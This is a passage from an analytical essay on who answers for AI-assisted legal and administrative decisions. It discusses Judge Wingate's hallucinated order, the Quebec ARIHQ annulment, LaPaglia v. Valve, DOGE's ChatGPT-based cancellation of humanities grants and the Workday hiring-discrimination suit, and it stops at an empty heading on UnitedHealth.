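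Wingate explained the errors only after Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote to him on 6 October to list them and ask for an explanation. Wingate (2025) replied on 21 October in a letter to the head of the office that administers the federal courts. He wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity "strictly as a foundational drafting assistant" to gather public information from the docket. He said that drafts in his chambers normally went through several levels of review, including a citation-checking tool, but this early draft had reached the docket without them. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight".

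Wingate said he had removed the faulty order so that nobody would cite it in future cases. He added that the docket recorded the replacement and that the clerk's office would keep a copy. He said he had taken "appropriate action" over the clerk's conduct, which he didn't describe. A second clerk would now review every draft independently before it reached him, and his staff would print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final draft.

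He accepted that it was his job to make sure the cases in his orders were real. But the letter doesn't mention *Cousins*, which Mississippi Today had questioned three months earlier. His staff could not have printed that case from Westlaw. The corrected order still cited it at the appeal hearing the following August, so they seem to have applied the new check only to new drafts.

### Why "clerical" didn't work

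The state appealed to the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, and wanted the judge replaced, partly because of the AI errors (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). At the hearing on 31 August 2026, Judge Jerry Smith asked whether the court could be confident that the invented names and statements "didn't infect his ultimate reasoning" (Legal Tech Monitor, 2026).

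On 22 October, in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, the court cancelled the injunction and sent the case back for a different judge to hear. Smith wrote the opinion and Judge Kurt Engelhardt joined it. The third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the final paragraph, which contained those orders, so two of the three judges endorsed the court's criticism of Wingate.

In his letter, Wingate explained that he called the mistakes "clerical" because they came from a failure to confirm information and didn't affect the core legal reasoning or the judgment. Ordinarily, a clerical error is a slip in recording something that the writer had right. Wingate's letter contains an error of this kind, which could be corrected without changing anything else in the letter. He gives the case number correctly at the start, then twice writes 21 instead of 25, for 2025.

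The false claim about three institutions was different because it would have helped show that the law was already causing harm. If the claim influenced Wingate, he needed to reconsider whether the order was justified without it; otherwise, he needed to explain why it was there. The Fifth Circuit found that he had done neither. The court wrote that he "merely excised" the false facts and never explained why the order should still stand (extracts reprinted in the National Law Review, 2026).

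Wingate's position had some merit. Whether a law restricts speech depends largely on its wording, and a judge could reach the same conclusion whichever groups had sued. He might have thought the case through properly while a clerk's draft got the supporting facts wrong. But the draft also misquoted the law four times, and in a dispute about the law's wording, those errors are hard to separate from the legal reasoning.

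The "clerical" explanation is also hard to reconcile with the view that the signatory is the author. On that view, the judge's reasons are the ones in the text he signed, and he can't disown the false parts while relying on better reasoning he kept to himself. The Fifth Circuit held him to that text. It wrote that the district court, "or perhaps, being charitable, its AI agent", had ignored and manipulated the law, but it treated the orders as the judge's, so the result would have been the same whichever of them had done it.

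Wingate lost the case for other reasons besides the invented material. The Fifth Circuit also found that he had misread Supreme Court precedent and accepted the plaintiffs' claims while barely considering the state's arguments. Those are ordinary judicial errors, and an appeals court can vacate an injunction for them even when no AI was involved. We therefore can't tell from *Fitch* what the court would have done if the order had contained sound legal analysis and a few invented plaintiffs.

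### What followed for the judge and the parties

An appeals court rarely takes a case away from a judge. The Fifth Circuit has two tests for doing so and found that Judge Wingate's case met both. It thought that returning the case to him would lower public respect for the courts, and that the benefit of a new judge outweighed the burden of repeating work. The court also found that an objective observer might question whether the proceedings were impartial, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026).

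Wingate suffered public humiliation but no formal penalty. Robinson contrasts this with the treatment of lawyers, who can be fined and referred to disciplinary bodies for filing invented citations. Wingate lost one case and remained a judge. He reported acting only on the clerk's conduct.

The parties had more at stake. The plaintiffs lost the order that protected them and had to argue again before a judge new to the case. They had several weeks to ask for a rehearing, and one of their lawyers, McKenna Raney, said the law would take effect seven days after that deadline passed or the court refused to rehear the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026). Orders that the appeals court considered indefensible had kept the state from enforcing parts of its law for 15 months.

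The Fifth Circuit narrowed the law's reach but didn't decide whether the law is constitutional. It said the law doesn't apply to scholarly work or student groups and doesn't stop classes from discussing Martin Luther King Jr. or the Ku Klux Klan. Raney welcomed those exemptions but called the rules on other discussions "murky". Because the court also rejected Wingate's legal analysis, we can't know how the plaintiffs would have fared if he had checked the first order.

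### Errors in New Jersey and Oklahoma

Judge Neals withdrew his New Jersey opinion on the same day that Wingate withdrew his order. The opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained fake quotations from them, according to the ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation*. Neals blamed the errors on an intern's use of AI. Both judges later said that the documents hadn't gone through their chambers' usual review, according to MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use*.

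In both cases, treating the judge who signed as the author brought part of the benefit that defenders of this view promise. The lawyers who spotted the errors knew whose chambers to contact, and the judge could withdraw the document without anyone first identifying the clerk or the intern. But both chambers had skipped their own review procedures, and the official documents gave no sign of this. The parties learned of it only because the errors were glaring enough for their lawyers to notice and a senator then asked questions.

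Making the drafter the author wouldn't solve this problem. Dechert recounts that a state judge in Oklahoma signed an order citing two cases that don't exist, and told an investigator that he had drafted it himself and used ChatGPT for research.

### Whether blame makes signatories check

Defenders of the view reply that a signatory who answers for every error, whoever made it, has a strong reason to read the draft before signing. Excusing her because an AI system wrote the draft would, they argue, remove that reason.

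A simple calculation shows when the reply works. Suppose a check takes the signatory *c* hours. Let *q* be the chance that the draft contains an error the check would catch, *d* the chance that somebody exposes the error after she signs, and *L* the trouble that exposure would cause her, measured in hours of her time. If blame is her only concern, the check is worth her while when *c* < *q* × *d* × *L*. With made-up figures and *L* set at 200 hours:

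| Check | Time needed (*c*) | Chance of error (*q*) | Chance of exposure (*d*) | Expected trouble avoided | Worth it to her? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up every citation | 1 hour | 5% | 90% | 9 hours | Yes |
| Weigh the evidence again | 3 hours | 5% | 10% | 1 hour | No |
| Look up every citation in a better AI system's draft | 1 hour | 0.5% | 90% | 0.9 hours | No |

Blame encourages the signatory to look for errors that other people can easily prove. An opponent can show in minutes that a cited case doesn't exist, but may never be able to show that a judge gave an email too little weight. The incentive to check also weakens as the AI system improves, although an error the signatory misses harms the losing party just as much as before.

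The signatory's calculation doesn't include that harm, *H*. For her to take full account of it, the penalty would have to be *H*/*d*, or ten times the harm if only one error in ten is discovered. Wingate's penalty was far smaller, and few people would want judges to work under such a threat. But judges also check drafts out of pride and a sense of duty, so the calculation probably underestimates how carefully they check.

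Wingate's new procedures are some evidence for the defenders' reply. After the errors became public, he added a second reader and a check on every citation, a year before the Fifth Circuit ruled. But this is his own account, and nobody has published evidence of how well the changes work. He and Neals were fully answerable for their orders in July 2025, and that wasn't enough to prevent either mistake.

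We can't conclude from these cases that blame generally fails to prevent errors. We know about them because the checks failed, while an order that a nervous judge rereads and corrects usually goes unreported. Measuring the effect of blame would require comparing error rates among signatories who face different penalties, including those whose errors nobody has exposed.

Blame can also make errors harder to correct after the judge has signed. The Fifth Circuit thought embarrassment would tempt Wingate to prove that his first conclusion had been right, and counted this as a reason to reassign the case to another judge. A signatory who expects blame also has a reason to hide the evidence. Wingate removed his original order from the public docket, though he gave a different reason for doing so. The appeals judges had a copy only because the state's lawyers had attached one to a later motion,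 and they wrote that they were "lucky" to have it.

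## The view that whoever decides must do the reasoning

Judge Wingate's signature was genuine, but it did not show how much of the case he had thought through. Some judges and scholars therefore hold that a person with the power to decide must weigh the arguments herself for the decision to be hers. On this view, if she hands that work to someone else, or to an AI system, she has delegated the judgement that her office required her to exercise.

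### Being heard by the person who decides

Suppose the warehouse worker's best evidence is her manager's remark that the night shift needed younger legs. She has a right to have it heard, even if she loses. Her argument can affect the outcome only by persuading someone who controls that outcome. If a clerk or an AI system weighs the remark, and the judge then reads a finished page explaining why it proves nothing, the judge first sees her argument alongside a rebuttal.

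The judge may approve the page in good faith, and the page may be right, but she has only checked an answer. No one with the power to rule for the worker considered the remark while the outcome was still open.

A legal maxim for this view is "he who decides must hear". The Quebec Superior Court's *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec* (2026) takes it from a 1985 Canadian federal ruling, which explained that people have a real hearing only if the person deciding their case hears them.

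In *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, Pasquale (2025) uses the Australian case *Tickner v Chapman* to show how much a court can demand. First Nations women objected to a development on land they considered sacred, but refused to disclose their grounds publicly. A statute required the minister to consider their representations, and he relied on a summary of them. Justice Burchett wrote that a minister may have help in finding out what the representations contain, but must judge their worth himself. Justice Kiefel was stricter, writing that a minister who has only a summary is considering "someone else's view of them".

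Under Burchett's approach, the worker's judge could probably use an AI-written chronology, provided she decided for herself how much weight to give the manager's remark. But Kiefel would want her to read the remark in the worker's own statement.

### An award with five invented authorities

On 22 April 2026, Judge Martin Sheehan applied the duty to AI in his *ARIHQ* decision. It is the first publicly reported case of a court annulling an arbitral award over AI-generated reasoning, according to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026).

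Centre de Santé Osman provides residential care for adults in Montréal under contract with the public health service. It signed its contracts in August 2019 but received its first resident only in July 2022, and it claimed about C$1.2 million for the period in between. The health service gave its final refusal on 3 November 2021. Osman's trade association, ARIHQ, had negotiated an agreement that gave care homes 90 days to object in writing, but it did not object until 1 August 2024.

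The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten, and Michel Jeanniot took the case. He heard them for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later because the objection came too late. Osman and the association asked the court to annul his award.

They argued that a contract can't shorten the three years that Québec law allows for such a claim. Sheehan rejected this. A court can't annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, and in any case the Court of Appeal had already upheld a contract that gave a builder 120 days to notify a claim. So a genuine precedent supported much the same conclusion as Jeanniot's, but he hadn't relied on it.

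He had relied on one article and four rulings that don't exist. Nobody could find the article, which the award attributed to a legal scholar. The reference numbers of three court rulings led to unrelated cases. SOQUIJ, Québec's legal information service, confirmed that the fourth ruling, an arbitral award about a 30-day limit in a contract, didn't exist either. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit set by the Labour Code, not by a contract.

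Santé Québec, which now runs the health service, argued that without an expert witness the court shouldn't conclude that Jeanniot had used AI or that the authorities were fictitious. Sheehan replied that a civil claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not, and that anyone could look up the reference numbers and see what they referred to.

The Quebec Superior Court inferred from the citations that Jeanniot had probably delegated his authority and given up his role of reviewing the result. The five invented authorities were the only ones he used to support his own analysis, since every other case in the award appeared in his summaries of the parties' arguments.

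Québec law lists failure to follow the arbitration procedure as a ground for annulling an award, though it doesn't list AI use. Sheehan held that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision from that person. He gave four reasons why the arbitrator must also write the decision: the parties chose him, writing improves the reasoning, deliberations are secret, and the public needs to trust the process. On writing, he cited the Court of Appeal's observation that people who judge often discover a first impression was wrong only when they try to justify it. The arbitrator in the electrical subcontractor's case had that experience with the site manager's email.

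Osman and the association had also argued that Jeanniot denied them a hearing, but they withdrew that argument. The principle "He who decides must hear" therefore supported the ruling but was not its legal basis.

### How far the ruling goes

Sheehan accepted that decision-makers may use clerks, research assistants and translators, draw on notes from the lawyers, and consult colleagues. But they must remain responsible for the drafting, so that nobody could conclude that a helper had taken it over.

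Sheehan also wrote that an award need not be set aside just because it contains a wrong reference or the arbitrator used AI to help draft it. If the use was minimal or concerned a less important issue, a court should weigh how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the process, and how much it affected the award. In Jeanniot's award, the invented references were central, and a party could reasonably think that Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had looked them up. Sheehan ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

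Sheehan argues sometimes from a duty to decide and sometimes from a duty to write, but a judge can decide first and then draft with AI, as Judge Rodriguez sometimes does. Sheehan says the Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines clearly prohibit judges from delegating the drafting of a decision to AI, but the passage he quotes prohibits delegating decision-making authority and doesn't mention drafting.

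Lawyers therefore read the case differently. Blake (2026), in *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision*, concludes that decision-makers may not delegate the writing of reasons to anyone, whether parties, lawyers, tribunal staff or, now, AI. Mayer Brown reads the case as allowing AI to assist an arbitrator but not to drive the decision. Both can cite passages that support their reading. An arbitrator in Québec who decides a case alone, has AI write up the decision and checks every citation can't yet know whether her award will stand.

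Arbitration bodies mostly leave the same gap. Mondaq's *Delegation Of Decision-Making Powers To AI In Arbitration* compares guidance from five of them and finds that all forbid arbitrators to delegate the decision. The Silicon Valley Arbitration & Mediation Center's wording is the broadest, covering "any part of their personal mandate", but people disagree about whether that mandate includes writing.

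The ruling rests largely on what the parties agreed to, so it is less of a problem for the AAA's AI arbitrator than it might seem. Both sides in those arbitrations agree in advance to an AI draft, whereas the warehouse worker is before a court and has not agreed to one.

### Whether invented citations prove delegation

The judgment doesn't give Jeanniot's side, but a comment under his name appeared below Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026), a news report on the ruling. The commenter says that he wrote the whole award alone, and that his reasoning was already complete when he added references that had been "offered" to him, which were only meant to illustrate it. He admits that he had no procedure for checking the additions and trusted the help he had asked for, but he denies that this amounts to delegation. He never mentions AI or says who or what offered the references.

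The comment is unsworn, and nobody has tested it. But it describes something that could easily happen, and the invented citations can't rule it out. Compare two accounts of the award. In one, an AI system wrote the reasoning and the arbitrator passed it. In the other, the arbitrator wrote the reasoning and an AI system supplied the authorities. The evidence changes the odds between them as follows:

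odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of fake citations if AI wrote the reasoning ÷ chance of fake citations if AI only supplied authorities)

If the AI system is equally likely to invent cases in both situations, the fraction is 1 and the citations are not evidence of who did the reasoning. Suppose instead that the chances are 40% and 30%, and both accounts seemed equally likely at first. The probability that AI wrote the reasoning then rises from 50% to 57%. This is weak evidence, but it would be enough for a court that only asks what is more likely than not.

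The wording of the award is inconclusive. Three of its paragraphs are almost entirely about what the invented rulings "confirm" or "emphasise", so whoever supplied the references probably supplied sentences too. Other paragraphs are based on the contract clause itself and have no citations, which fits the comment better.

The citations prove that Jeanniot never looked up his sources. Sheehan's finding that he failed to review the result is therefore better supported than the finding that he delegated his authority.

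Someone who holds this view can answer that the comment doesn't help Jeanniot much. If the invented rulings reassured him, his reasoning rested partly on law he had never read. If they made no difference, the award gave Osman reasons that weren't Jeanniot's own. Judge Wingate had a similar difficulty when he said that invented facts hadn't affected his legal reasoning. But carelessness about footnotes is a lesser fault than letting a machine decide, and a court that treats the carelessness as proof that a machine decided may condemn an arbitrator for something he didn't do.

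The secrecy of deliberations protects an arbitrator's independent judgement, but also makes it harder to tell whether he exercised that judgement. Sheehan relied on the arbitrator's duty to keep deliberations secret as a reason not to share them with outsiders. According to the comment, a duty of reserve also kept its author from correcting the court's incomplete picture.

The duty to reason is therefore easiest to enforce against careless people. If an arbitrator handed an entire case to an AI system that cited only real precedents, the losing party would have no false citations to use as evidence, and *ARIHQ* offers no way to detect that the arbitrator had done so.

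### LaPaglia's undecided claim

*LaPaglia v. Valve* shows how little evidence a losing party may have of an arbitrator's AI use. John LaPaglia, the game-store customer who accused his arbitrator of leaving the decision to AI, had claimed that the store's owner, Valve, broke competition law and made him overpay by about $3,267. The arbitrator, Michael Saydah, rejected the claim in January 2025.

LaPaglia relied on Saydah's own remarks as well as the award's style and ChatGPT's opinion of it. Law360's *Consumer Wants Steam Award Axed, Says Arbitrator Used AI* (2025) reported his allegation that Saydah told the parties he used AI to write articles and wanted to decide quickly because of a trip to the Galápagos Islands. One of the award's unexplained claims was that the gaming platform Roblox had succeeded with horror elements. LaPaglia's lawyers called this false because Roblox is a children's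 game.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* reproduces Valve's answer. Valve said the only evidence was ChatGPT's opinion about one paragraph of a 27-page award. It added that LaPaglia's arbitration lawyer had recently been in trouble for filing AI-fabricated citations, and that the court petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 case that doesn't contain it.

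In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed the petition on 9 December 2025 for lack of jurisdiction, so it did not rule on the AI question. The petition raised no issue of federal law, and without one, a federal court can hear a dispute between citizens of different states only if it involves more than $75,000. LaPaglia had won nothing in the arbitration and had sought at most $9,800 in damages. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June.

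LaPaglia had proposed a different way to deal with uncertainty from the one Sheehan later used. He cited a case in which a federal appeals court cancelled an award because an unqualified impostor had sat on the panel and nobody could tell how much he had influenced the other arbitrators. LaPaglia argued by analogy that once a party proves an AI system took part in the judging, a court should cancel the award without requiring proof that the AI changed the result.

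That approach spares the losing party from having to prove what the arbitrator would have decided without the draft, which nobody can know. But it would also void sound awards over trivial uses of AI and give losing parties a reason to look for such uses. Sheehan's approach avoids this by weighing the effect of the AI use, but it works well only where that effect is visible. The AAA's own standards for AI call for arbitrators to rely on direct review of the evidence, but as Mondaq's *AI In Arbitration* points out, they don't explain how a party would prove a breach or what the consequences should be.

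### Reasons without a reasoner

Frank Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, argues that thinking is a duty officials can't delegate. His main example is a plan by Nevada's employment department to use a Google AI service in appeals over unemployment benefits. The system would read the hearing transcript and documents, recommend an outcome and supply the analysis. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

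Defenders of such plans compare the AI system to a clerk who writes memos for a judge. Pasquale replies that the comparison fails because clerks apply legal reasoning to a world they have experienced, while a language model predicts the next piece of text. A model can't feel what a refusal would do to someone without an income.

This is the weaker part of his case. A model's analysis of a benefits rule may be right or wrong regardless of how the model produces it, and a human referee who has never lost a job may not feel much either. If later systems reason better than most clerks, people will find the objection less convincing.

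Pasquale also argues that the comparison is irrelevant. This is a stronger point because it doesn't depend on how good the AI system is. In *Tickner*, people wrote the summary, and the minister still failed in his duty because the statute required him to consider the representations himself. Even a flawless summary wouldn't have met that requirement, and a flawless AI draft wouldn't either if the law gives the person affected a right to have the decision-maker consider the matter personally.

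Countries differ on whether the law requires officials to do their own reasoning. British and Australian courts can overturn a decision when an official relied so heavily on technology that he didn't exercise his own discretion. Pasquale notes that American law has no equivalent doctrine and focuses on whether an agency explained its action. An AI system can produce an explanation in seconds, so this test gives little protection against an official who hasn't thought about the case. Pasquale wants a human to give the reasons in many cases, in response to the arguments people actually made.

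He makes an exception for decisions that are both simple and minor, such as whether to grant an online application for a fishing licence. These don't need a reasoned ruling, as long as the applicant can appeal to a person soon afterwards.

### Owning a judgement

Ye (2026), in *When No One Owns the Judgment*, worries instead that an AI system can shape an evaluation or decision that no person or institution is prepared to stand behind. Ye calls this an unowned judgement. To own a judgement, someone must understand it, endorse it, be able to defend it, and take responsibility for correcting it if it causes harm.

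Ye's examples come from journalism and from peer review, in which researchers assess one another's papers. One reviewer forms her own opinion of a paper and uses AI to polish the wording. Another submits AI-generated objections that he can't evaluate. Only the second has submitted a judgement that nobody owns. A reviewer may adopt an AI-generated criticism if she has assessed it independently and can defend it from her own understanding of the paper.

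In 2026, the machine-learning conference ICML barred some reviewers from using AI, planted hidden prompts to catch those who did, and rejected hundreds of submissions because of violations. Ye objects that detecting AI use doesn't show which judgements a reviewer delegated or whether she could defend them.

*When No One Owns the Judgment* is a short workshop paper that offers arguments, not measurements. It doesn't discuss courts, but its test applies easily to them. The judge in the worker's case would have to be able to explain why the manager's remark didn't show bias, answer an objection, and say that this was her own conclusion, even if she wasn't the first to think of it.

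This makes the test easier to meet than a duty to write, and perhaps too easy. An experienced judge can defend almost any plausible ruling once she has read it, including one she wouldn't have reached herself. Her defence shows that she understands the ruling, but not that the other side ever had a chance of persuading her.

The test also requires someone who can question the decision-maker. An editor can question a reviewer, and a hospital can question a doctor about an order. But courts and arbitral institutions shield their decision-makers from such questions, so usually only the judge knows whether she can defend her reasons.

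The duties to write, to weigh and to be able to defend a decision lead to different results in ordinary situations:

| What the judge does | Wrote the reasons, as Blake requires? | Weighed the arguments, as in *Tickner*? | Can defend each judgement, as Ye requires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the file, decides, has AI write the reasons, edits them | No | Yes | Yes, if she checks every reason |
| Reads only an AI summary, then decides and writes | Yes | No | Doubtful, since she can't answer for what the summary left out |
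| Reads the file and an AI draft, tests the draft and agrees with it | No | Yes, if she kept an open mind | Yes |
| Writes everything, then adds authorities she hasn't read | Mostly | Mostly | Not for those authorities |
| Reads an AI draft, finds it sensible and signs | No | No | No |

All of them condemn a judge who merely signs. They disagree about a judge who decides first and then has AI write the decision, as the judges who spoke to Wu say they do. That judge would breach a duty to write, but a judge who wrote every word from a misleading summary would not. This seems backwards in the warehouse worker's case, because the judge who read only the summary may never have seen the remark.

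### Human deciders who don't do the reasoning

One objection is that people have never met this standard. Ministers sign briefs they have skimmed, and judges adopt clerks' drafts. In another Australian case, *Carrascalao*, the submissions ran to more than 700 pages. Pasquale himself thinks the minister didn't have to read every page, only consider the core arguments and the points that might decide the case.

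He also acknowledges that rubber-stamping is much older than AI. Another law professor, Adam Samaha, has argued that it can be justified, for example when overworked officials have no better way to reach decent decisions with the resources they have. If the duty also disqualifies many human decisions, it is unfair to invoke it only against decisions made with AI.

People who hold this view reply that a duty doesn't disappear because people neglect it. The minister in *Tickner* relied on human helpers, and the judges still found that he hadn't done what the law required. AI also makes neglect easier, since an official who once had to wait for a colleague's draft can now get one in minutes.

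Defenders of this view sometimes add that when a judge adopts a clerk's draft, at least a person has thought about the case. This is true, and it may matter a good deal to the person affected by the decision. But it changes the view, because if the clerk's thinking is enough, then some human must do the reasoning, though not necessarily the person who decides.

Samaha has considered audits of how thoughtful decisions are, but he sees problems with them. Auditors would have to define rubber-stamping and verify it, the audits would cost money, and the people with the power to order them may not want them. Without audits or something similar, the duty depends mostly on the conscience of the person who has it.

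### Delay

Careful reasoning takes time, and people can lose their homes while they wait for a decision. Droit-inc's *Trois ans de délibéré* (2026) describes an extreme case. Francine Beaulieu, an arbitrator in Québec, finished hearing a dismissed employee's grievances in January 2020. She had to decide by 22 April 2020 but postponed her award 13 times and issued it 1,175 days late, ruling against the employee. In October 2026 a court refused to make the employer pay Beaulieu's fee for writing the award.

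This case is a weaker argument for AI drafting than it first appears, because the reasoning itself wasn't what kept the employee waiting for more than three years. Beaulieu billed only 117 hours for writing, about three weeks of full-time work, and she attributed the postponements to her personal situation. An AI draft might have saved most of those hours, and perhaps it would have got her started.

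In Nevada, the time spent on each ruling matters more. A referee who spent five minutes on each ruling instead of three hours could issue 36 times as many. Someone who needs unemployment benefits to pay the rent could reasonably prefer a quick decision that a referee barely considered to a careful one next year, especially if mistakes in quick decisions are easy to correct.

Mistakes may not be easy to correct, though. Experts whom Pasquale cites warn that a Nevada court reviewing such a ruling can't substitute its own judgement for the referee's. The referee may therefore be the last person who can decide what happened. If she spends five minutes on the facts, a claimant whose hearing the AI system misunderstood may have no later chance to get the error corrected.

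Pasquale answers the problem of volume by proposing that more people decide. If a minister has too many cases to consider, perhaps the country needs more ministers, or parliament should share the duty among more officials. This respects the principle that whoever decides must do the reasoning, but it costs money. If a legislature refuses to hire more referees, claimants still face the delay.

As a middle course, a referee could spend an hour on the evidence and the arguments, decide, and then have AI write the ruling. She could still issue nearly three times as many rulings as before. This would satisfy a duty to weigh the arguments, but not a duty to write the reasons. She would lose the chance to discover her mistake while writing, and nobody in these disputes has measured how often writing changes a decision-maker's mind. The loss would be serious if it happened in one case in five, but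 most claimants would gladly accept it if it happened in one in 500.

### Between assisting and driving

Even people who accept this duty have trouble saying what help it allows. Canadian administrative law offers a starting point. According to Mondaq's *Delegatus Non Potest Delegare*, an official may delegate purely administrative work, but not work that calls for significant discretion or independent judgement, unless a statute allows it. Correcting spelling is clearly administrative work, unlike choosing the winner.

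Much of what AI systems do falls between clerical work and reasoning. Building a chronology looks clerical, but if the AI system leaves out the manager's remark, even a careful judge can't weigh it. Sheehan's list of permitted helpers doesn't solve this, because a research assistant can leave things out too.

Ye suggests that institutions settle the question in advance with ownership checkpoints. Each institution would list the judgements that a person must be able to explain and defend, and leave the rest of the process alone. In peer review, the list might include how new a paper's findings are, what its weaknesses are, and whether to accept it. In the worker's case, it might include whether the manager's remark shows bias and whether the employer's stated reason for dismissing her is believable.

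That line is more practical than one between assisting and driving, because a judge can know before she starts which questions she must answer herself. She can also use AI freely for everything else without wondering whether a court will later call it delegation. But a checkpoint about the manager's remark protects the worker only if the judge knows the manager made it, so the list must include reading the worker's own statement.

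## The view that the organisation should answer for the decision

On a third view, whoever designs a decision process should answer for the decisions that come out of it, because the person who signs them had little say in the design. A referee in Nevada who has five minutes for each ruling can't spend an hour on the evidence, however seriously she takes her duty to reason. Her department chooses the AI system, the number of cases and the time she gets for each.

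### What the signatory can't control

Suppose an insurer gives a reviewer 40 AI-drafted refusals a day. Reading a file properly takes half an hour, so she can read 16 in an eight-hour day. She can sign the other 24 unread, or fall behind and explain herself to her manager. If a refusal she signed unread denies care to someone who needed it, the insurer can dismiss her, but her replacement will also get 40 files a day. Only her managers can reduce the daily load to 16.

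The insurer also has more information than any one reviewer. If the model wrongly refuses rehabilitation after ankle fractures, each reviewer may see one such case a month and not suspect a wider problem. The insurer has all the cases and could notice the pattern.

Many people contribute to a refusal like this. One manager bought the model, another set the daily quota, an engineer adjusted the system and the reviewer signed. Each can truthfully say that the others did most of it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands: when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. Holding the organisation responsible avoids the problem, because the patient doesn't have to find out which employee did what.

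When the organisation doesn't answer for a decision, blame tends to fall on the person most directly involved. Montgomery (2026), in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants*, uses the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish's term for this, "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, a person with little control over a system absorbs the blame for a failure that its design produced. Montgomery adds that an organisation can also make the opposite excuse, that the system acted alone. It can choose whichever excuse does it less harm.

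The view fits some signatories badly. Judge Wingate signed the order, but he also ran his own chambers and set its review procedures. The insurer's reviewer, by contrast, had done exactly what her managers allowed.

### The cancelled humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship. McMahon (2026), in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, reconstructs how the grants were cancelled from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony.

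NEH staff first rated the agency's grants for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting body, then took over. One of them, Justin Fox, gave ChatGPT short descriptions of grants that the staff had not linked to DEI. He asked whether each related "at all to DEI" and told it to answer yes or no, with a reason in under 120 characters. He didn't define DEI, and neither he nor his colleague Nate Cavanaugh read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans and no for a series about veterans in West Texas.

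Fox copied ChatGPT's reasons into the list he sent to Michael McDonald, the agency's acting chairman, without telling him where they came from. McDonald objected to some of the cancellations but acknowledged in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his advice. DOGE staff then wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's signature and sent them from addresses outside the agency.

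The letters didn't give ChatGPT's reasons either. The version McMahon reproduces told grantees that their projects no longer served the agency's priorities and that they had materially failed to comply with their grant terms, although nobody had checked whether any of them had failed to comply.

In court the government made both of the excuses that Montgomery describes. It argued that McDonald had made the final decision, and that if anyone had classified grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had. On 7 May 2026 McMahon rejected both arguments. She found that DOGE had made the decision, without legal authority, and that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. She wrote that when the government adopts an AI system's classifications in its official actions, they become the government's own. WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of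 humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026) quotes her description of ChatGPT as "the Government's chosen instrument".

The judge ordered the government to withdraw the letters but didn't order it to pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. When she ruled, it wasn't clear whether the government would appeal.

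*American Council of Learned Societies* supports the organisational view on one important point, since the government couldn't pass responsibility to its software. But it shows that "the organisation" may be hard to identify. The letters came in the NEH's name, while one of its directors told a grantee that "this was not an agency decision". Which organisation had made the decision mattered legally because Congress had given power over the grants to the NEH's chairperson and none to DOGE. McMahon had to examine what particular people did before she could tell which organisation had acted.

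She could do that only because the government had to hand over its files. It first produced 27 documents, none of which explained how the grants had been chosen. After she ordered it to supply the full record, it produced about 3,700 more.

### Workday and the employers that use it

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software, and all of them rejected him. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, alleging that its tools discriminated by race, age and disability.

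Workday replies that people at those companies made the decisions. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* said that customers "maintain full control of their hiring process". Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’* reports that in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin still let the case continue, on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent by doing part of their hiring for them. She dismissed the claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally.

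On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed further claims under California's civil-rights law and federal disability law to go ahead. One alleges that the software used gaps in applicants' work history as a proxy for disability. The law firm Duane Morris explains in its podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that she did not decide whether the software discriminates.

The dispute is now about whether applicants can sue together. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, and the plaintiffs want to represent a much larger group in their other claims. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to reject the larger group and break up the existing one, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

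Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent. Workday is using the problem of many hands as a defence. Over 11,500 organisations use its software, and Mobley alone would have more than 100 separate disputes. An applicant who had to prove what each recruiter did with each application would probably give up.

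But Workday could be right about what happened. Each customer decides whether to switch on the three features the plaintiffs challenge, and a recruiter may reject someone without looking at a score. Workday adds that applicants described the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from almost 500 that hadn't. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that the software caused it. But finding out whether the software made a difference would require comparing how often similar applicants succeeded with and without it. The plaintiffs' expert couldn't analyse age because the data Workday disclosed doesn't include it.

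If the applicants win against Workday, the employers may still be liable as well. Montgomery points out that an employer answers for discriminatory hiring whether it built the screening tool or bought it.

### UnitedHealth's target

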